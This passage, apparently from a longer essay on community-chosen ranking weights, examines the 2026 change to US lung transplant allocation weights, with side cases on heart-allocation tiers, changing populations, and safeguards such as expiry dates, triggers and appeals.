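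| Typical harm from a mistake | Food goes where people need it less | A good project gets no grant that year | Vandalism stays, or a good edit disappears |
| Known live use | None | 43 grants in 2025 | Continuous |
| Who can change the rule | The charity | The foundation, with each year's committee | Tool operators, administrators and the Foundation |

The first two methods take a lot of each person's time. The Pittsburgh participants attended several sessions over a year, and a third of them did not finish. Winterthur paid its members 500 francs each. If the city with the van service paid all its 2,000 passengers the same amount, it would spend a million francs. It would have to use a small panel instead, and most passengers would be subject to weights that other people had set. Members of the Kultur Komitee were in a similar position to that panel, since they spent a foundation's money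 on other people's projects.

Mistakes also matter less in these systems than in many public services. An editor can restore a deleted sentence in seconds, and a pantry that misses one donation may get the next. Because these errors are small, a community can try a rule, watch what happens and adjust it. A welfare applicant who faces a needless investigation, or a patient who loses a place on the lung transplant list, cannot wait for the community to correct the rule.

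Shared aims made it easier to agree on the weights. In Pittsburgh, every group's average model had distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need, so people argued only about how to balance these aims. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how their method would work in a polarised community. Winterthur's committee could ease disagreements by funding 43 projects, but a school district choosing a single schedule does not have that option.

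Volunteers in Pittsburgh and on Wikipedia do much of the work, which also gives them a power that most users of public services and platforms lack. If drivers dislike the trips that a rule assigns, they can decline them, and the food goes undelivered. If Wikipedia's editors object to a tool, they can undo its edits or stop contributing. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy its text and start a rival under different rules. Bus passengers can't do the same with the buses. Users of a commercial feed do supply its posts, but the company owns the ranking system and the data behind it, and millions of people would have to leave together to hurt the company.

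## Keeping the community's choice in force after launch

In May 2026 the national transplant network, OPTN, changed the weights that rank candidates for donor lungs in the United States, a little over three years after they took effect. It raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favours candidates near the donor, from 10 to 15 per cent and cut all the others to compensate. OPTN did not ask the community to compare the goals again, and it invited public comment only after the new weights were in use.

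A chosen set of weights can stop working as intended in four ways. A higher authority can change the weights. Staff can bypass the ranking. People can adapt their behaviour to the score, so that it no longer measures what it used to. Or the population can change until the same weights lead to different results. A company that sets its own weights can respond to any of these as it likes, but a community that took part in the choice needs to know who may respond and how. In the lung dispute, staff first bypassed the ranking, and the network's board then changed the weights.

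### Organs that skip the ranking

An organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer a donor's lungs to candidates in order of score. If it skips candidates and gives the lungs to somebody further down the list, the network calls this "allocation out of sequence".

Following the list takes time. A member explained at a November 2025 committee meeting that each hospital has an hour to reply to the first notice and then 30 minutes for each of its candidates (OPTN, 2025). Working through the first 20 candidates could therefore take 11 hours, even if the hospitals are close together. Organs deteriorate in the meantime, so the rules let an organisation skip the list when it might otherwise lose the organ.

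Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) that each organisation decides for itself when that risk is high enough. An organisation may also skip the list to save effort or to favour a hospital it works with often. Since 2021 federal regulators have monitored how many organs each organisation wastes, which gives it another reason to place organs quickly. The share of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 2 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023.

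The published weights have no effect when an organ is allocated without following the list. This happened with about 15 per cent of donor lungs in 2024, so the community's weights applied to at most 85 per cent.

### The board's emergency vote

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, took up the problem in October 2025. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports HRSA's preliminary finding that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had risen since the composite score began in 2023. The number of hospitals on each ranked list had grown by half, so organisations had more calls to make (OPTN, 2025). Giving distance more weight would move nearby candidates up the list and reduce the number of hospitals near the top.

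HRSA had some regional evidence for its view. Compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the composite score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. This is more persuasive than a national before-and-after comparison, although the regions also differ in other ways. HRSA added that skipping patients exposed the network to lawsuits, which diverted money from patients.

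The board asked the lung committee for a proposal in time for its meeting on 20 November. On 17 November the committee looked at simulations of three new rating scales for distance, each with its own weight.

| Option | Weight on placement | Typical journey | Hospitals in the first 25 places | Waiting-list deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 18% | About 100 nautical miles shorter | 14, down from 16 | Stable |
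| Scale 2 | 15% | About 100 nautical miles shorter | 14, down from 16 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3 | 10% | About 100 nautical miles shorter | 15, down from 16 | Start to rise |

Even the more effective options removed only two of 16 hospitals from the top of a typical list. The simulations also suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and for the shortest candidates, who already had the lowest transplant rate.

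Twelve committee members voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine picked scale 2 with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained. Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15 per cent as an emergency action (OPTN, 2025). OPTN (2026) later described this as a response to a directive from HRSA, so the board may have had less freedom than the vote suggests.

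The other objectives had shared 90 points and now had to share 85, so the network multiplied each of their weights by 85/90.

| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patients under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Two candidates at the same distance from the donor stay in the same order, because all their other points shrink by the same proportion. When their distances differ, a given difference in the placement score now counts about 59 per cent more relative to a difference in any other factor (15/10 × 90/85).

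The board's resolution specified only the percentage, but the network also replaced its two rating scales for distance with a single new one. On the committee's fallback scale, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles away gets a quarter of the placement points. With a weight of 15, that candidate is 11.25 points behind someone next to the donor hospital. Under the old score, the placement gap could not exceed 10 points at any distance. To make up 11.25 points, the distant candidate would need nearly half of the points available for waiting-list survival.

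### The case against the change

The first objection was that the problem was already disappearing. HRSA figures presented at the board meeting showed that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was approaching its level before the composite score was introduced. Some board members doubted that the improvement would last once people stopped watching. Their worry was reasonable, but it supported continued monitoring more than a change to the weights. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the rate across all organs fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began. The new lung weights took effect only in May 2026, so they cannot have caused that fall.

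The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also questioned the diagnosis. ISHLT (2026) argues that out-of-sequence allocation increases whenever organs are shared over a wider area, as it did for livers from 2020 and kidneys from 2021, and is not a result of the composite score itself. This argument supports HRSA's case as much as it weakens it, because the lung score did widen sharing, and if that was the cause, giving more weight to distance is a logical remedy. The society's stronger objection is that nobody had shown the extra five points would reduce the skipping. The network expects the change to improve compliance but not to end the problem.

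Other remedies left the weights alone. The committee had spent more than a year on ways to make offers faster, which the board had approved but the network had not yet put into practice. OPTN (2025) lists completing this work among the committee's suggestions, along with a common strategy for all organs. ISHLT (2024) had supported a plan for filters that spare a hospital offers it would refuse anyway. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that more weight on distance could even increase skipping, if hospitals tried to make up for the access their short or type O patients had lost.

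Patient groups objected mainly to the process. Three months after an emergency vote, they had seen no start date for the change. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation, with the support of 17 other groups, wrote to HRSA and the network to ask when the change would take effect, when the public could comment and why the board had overruled its experts (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026).

An emergency action takes effect before public comment instead of after it. The network had used one for lungs before. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) describes how, in November 2017, after a patient sued for access to lungs from further away, the network replaced local donation areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. The procedure has therefore both widened and narrowed patients' access. ISHLT disputes that circumstances in 2025 called for an emergency action,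 and it points to remarks at the board meeting suggesting that HRSA's concerns about extending composite scores to other organs had influenced the decision.

### How much template letters count

Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July 2026 (OPTN, 2026), opening exactly six months after the vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered supporters a "one-minute automated letter template", which nearly 350 people had used shortly before the deadline, toward a goal of 500. Each letter asks the board to restore the old weights and gives the same four objections, with space for a personal reason.

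The letters are good evidence that several hundred people cared enough to object. Many of the writers were patients or relatives, whom the 2020 exercise had reached in much smaller numbers. But the letters cannot show what share of the public agrees, because a group that opposed the change recruited the writers and no one ran a similar campaign in favor. Patients who would move up the list under the new weights probably don't know it.

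Receiving 350 copies of an objection also doesn't make it 350 times as likely to be right. The people who sent the template accused the board of "bucking decades of protocol" by acting before public comment, overlooking the emergency action of 2017. Sending it also didn't require them to weigh any trade-offs. Somebody who prefers 10 per cent to 15 might accept 12 if it meant fewer patients were skipped, or might want 5.

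The personal passages are worth reading one by one. A parent from Oregon wrote that their daughter had waited more than three years and had to go to another state, over five hours away by car, because Oregon has no lung transplant centre. The placement efficiency score leaves out the burden of that journey because it measures the distance between the donor's hospital and the transplant hospital.

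Other commenters wrote their own arguments, and the board should judge each argument on its merits even if only one person made it. In comments reproduced in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha proposed replacing the fixed circle with areas that each contain a similar number of donors. These areas would be smaller where donors are more plentiful, which could shorten journeys without taking points from patients who are hard to match.

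### What is known about the new weights

In September 2026 the network still described the 15 per cent weight as in effect while the proposal went through the formal policy process. The studies so far model who would move up or down the list but do not count deaths or transplants under the new weights.

The most detailed analysis covers 3,917 adult lung transplant candidates at 61 hospitals. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports that 23.9 per cent of the candidates ranked in the top ten under the old weights would drop out of the top ten under the new ones. Candidates with type O blood and others who are hard to match would lose more priority than most. Maryam Valapour, who led the simulations published in 2022, is one of the researchers.

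The study also estimates how many suitable donors each candidate can effectively draw on, counting distant donors for less. This number was already about 30 per cent lower in the West than in the Midwest, and the new weights would reduce it in every region and widen the differences. The wider differences are more worrying than the overall fall, which is partly built into the measure because the new weights discount distant donors more. The supply of lungs stays the same, so a new ranking cannot by itself reduce transplants in every region.

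It will take a long time to find out whether more people die. The 2022 simulations, which used the old distance scales, predicted nine more waiting-list deaths over two years with a placement weight of 15 per cent than with 10. That would add four or five deaths a year to about 130, a total that would typically vary by about 11 through chance alone. HRSA told the committee that data on the effects would be available after about two months, but the expected increase over two months is less than one death, too small to detect. Two months might be enough to see whether organisations skip the list less often, because skips are far more frequent than deaths. In June 2026, however, OPTN (2026) recorded that the public dashboard still could not show such skips by organ.

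### When doctors respond to the score

The American rules for allocating donor hearts show that a ranking can change the treatment it is supposed to measure. Since 2018, the national transplant network has sorted adult heart candidates into six tiers of urgency, based partly on the devices keeping them alive. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery, go into the second tier. Those with a long-lasting implanted pump go into the fourth, which gives them lower priority than they had before 2018. After the change, the share of patients with a balloon pump while waiting rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent.

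A doctor whose patient could manage with either device now has a reason to choose the balloon pump, because the patient will get a heart sooner. The patient takes on extra risks, including bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs. As more doctors do this, the second tier fills with patients who are less ill than the tier was meant for, and those who need a balloon pump face more competition for hearts.

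The increase does not prove that doctors were gaming the rules. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor may see signs of danger that the tiers don't account for, and choose a device partly to correct the ranking. But a patient's place then depends on how willing their doctor is to do this, and patients whose doctors follow the rules end up worse off.

One remedy is to rely more on measurements that doctors can't easily influence. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposed score based on five laboratory results and four devices. Applied to past donor hearts, it would have moved 67 per cent of recipients down the list. The first candidate on each list would have had a 15.7 per cent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2 per cent under the current tiers. But the test used records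 from before doctors had any reason to respond to the score, and the score still depends partly on devices. Anagnostides and colleagues also suggest random audits, with a penalty when a doctor cannot justify a device. Audits need only a few checks to have an effect, but they take up clinicians' time and may discourage doctors from using a device that an unusual patient needs.

A composite score removes the sudden jumps between tiers, so a small change in treatment gains less, but doctors and patients can still respond to the score in other ways. Sinha argues that lung specialists refer patients later once they see that moderately ill candidates gain no advantage in the ranking. Sinha also suspects that transplanting patients so late has shortened lives, but admits this is hard to prove. The new weight on distance may also give candidates more reason to register at a second hospital in a region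 with many donors. Only about 2 per cent of heart candidates register at more than one hospital, but 80 per cent of those who do get a transplant, compared with 73 per cent of the others. Candidates with multiple registrations are also more likely to be white and to have a college degree, so a weight that encourages the practice could favour people who can afford to travel.

### When the population changes

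A community can also lose the result it chose without anyone changing the weights or responding to them. Suppose the city with the van service set w at 0.7, which selected Fast when remote districts made up 20 per cent of trips. Under Fast, passengers wait 8 minutes in busy districts and 68 in remote ones, so the average wait rises as remote passengers book more trips.

| Share of trips in remote districts | Average wait, Fast | Average wait, Middle | Total, Fast | Total, Middle |
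|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 min | 26 min | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 26 min | 28.4 min | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Middle overtakes Fast once remote districts make up about 22 per cent of trips, even if the waits in each district stay the same. That may be what residents would want, since more people now suffer the long waits. But if they chose w = 0.7 because they had seen and liked the Fast plan, somebody should tell them that the weight now selects Middle.

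The mix of people waiting for lungs is also changing. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital noted in their comment that about 48 per cent of candidates are 60 or older and that scarring lung diseases account for a growing share of transplants. Older patients with these diseases tend to get fewer points for survival after a transplant. As their number grows, the same weight on survival puts more people at a disadvantage than it did when the community compared the goals in 2020. The directors speak for patients like their own, in a state with an unusually old population, but the network could test their claim by applying the same weights to the old and new waiting lists.

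### Publishing the weights and limiting who can change them

The most basic safeguard is to publish the weights and keep a dated record of every change, with the reasons and the votes. The network did most of this, and without it neither ISHLT nor the Cleveland researchers could have examined the decision. However, publication did not stop the board. The record also had gaps when people needed it. Patient groups had no start date in February, and a website fault hid new comments from 22 May until board members asked about it in June. The main drawback of publication is that doctors can see which treatments earn points.

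A community can also give one body the sole power to change the weights. Under the lung policy, the board had this power and used it. The board had a claim to that power because its 34 members had won their seats in a national special election, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement*. However, a single body may be unable to act when it is needed. In March 2026 the board temporarily could not conduct official business (OPTN, 2026), so it could not have corrected an urgent mistake.

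A rule requiring the lung committee's consent would have blocked the change. It would also have given a veto to a committee with many transplant doctors, whose hospitals gain or lose when the rules on distance change. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that small rural hospitals benefit from wider sharing and urban ones from narrower sharing. A German works council has a similar veto over redundancy points, but employees elect the council, and a conciliation committee can settle a deadlock.

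A narrower rule would limit emergency actions to listed dangers, such as an immediate threat to patients' safety. In June 2026 the board heard proposals for emergency actions after donor organs had transmitted HIV and West Nile virus (OPTN, 2026), and few people would want to delay a new infection test for six weeks of comment. The lung change would probably not have qualified under this rule, because the network took more than five months to put it into practice. That was enough time for three comment periods as long as the one it eventually held. People would then have commented on a proposal instead of a policy already in force, though the board could still have approved it. In 2021, before the composite score existed, the American Society of Transplantation asked the network to clarify how the community would have a say in later changes (AST, 2021).

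### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

Under the board's resolution, the change expires twelve months after its effective date unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after public comment. This puts the burden on those who want to keep it. The resolution made the change effective "upon notice" to the network's members, but the new weights came into use only in May 2026, so the change could expire around the end of 2026 or in May 2027, depending on which date counts. An expiry date would have been less helpful for the original weights, because it would have forced the board to reopen the community's choice even if nothing had gone wrong.

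A trigger starts a review only when something measurable happens. Suppose the 2023 policy had required a review whenever more than 10 per cent of lungs went out of sequence for six months, and had ended it if the rate returned to its old level. The 2024 rate of 15 per cent would have started a review, and the fall in late 2025 would probably have ended it without a new weight. Several committee members had asked for another three to six months of data for much the same reason, and most of that time passed anyway before the change took effect. The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep starting reviews, and if organisations know the figure, they may aim to stay just below it.

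Monitoring each group separately would have made less difference, because the committee already had separate forecasts for children, short candidates and type O patients. Combining those forecasts might have helped. The registry's representative warned that the disadvantages of being short and having type O blood multiply. Sinha noted that no published analysis had examined the combined effect of the three changes made since 2023 to the treatment of blood type: the original rule, the correction that September and the cut in 2025. Clear results take longest to emerge for small subgroups, so a network that waits for statistical certainty will leave them unprotected the longest.

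Monitoring is most useful when it leads to a remedy for the people already harmed. For years, kidney programmes used an equation that took race into account and disadvantaged Black candidates. From 2023 the transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time those candidates had lost. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for others, though the rate declined afterwards. Restoring waiting time can help kidney patients because many of them can wait for years, but it would come too late for someone who died waiting for lungs.

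### Exceptions and appeals

A review board can protect candidates whom the formula treats badly by granting exceptions that raise their scores. The 2026 change kept the exceptions that the board had already approved, but OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains that the change reduced their points in proportion. A candidate whom the board had granted 20 of the 25 points for waiting-list survival now has 18.89 of 23.61. The exception is worth as much as before relative to other patients' urgency, but less relative to distance. Exceptions therefore could not have shielded patients from the change. If doctors now request more of them to compensate, more cases will depend on the review board's decisions and fewer on the published weights.

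An appeal challenges the rule itself. The patient groups resubmitted their objections on 13 April 2026 through the network's formal channel for critical comments, several weeks before the new weights took effect. The network went ahead with the change because nothing required it to wait for an answer. An appeal that suspended the change until an independent panel ruled might have led the network to finish the modelling that the committee had requested.

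The power to suspend a change could also do harm. In September 2023 the network corrected the points for blood type five days after its board approved the fix. If any group had been able to suspend the fix by appealing, type O patients would have kept losing transplants while the panel deliberated. A panel could avoid this if it had to decide within days whether to suspend a change, and first asked which patients the delay would harm.
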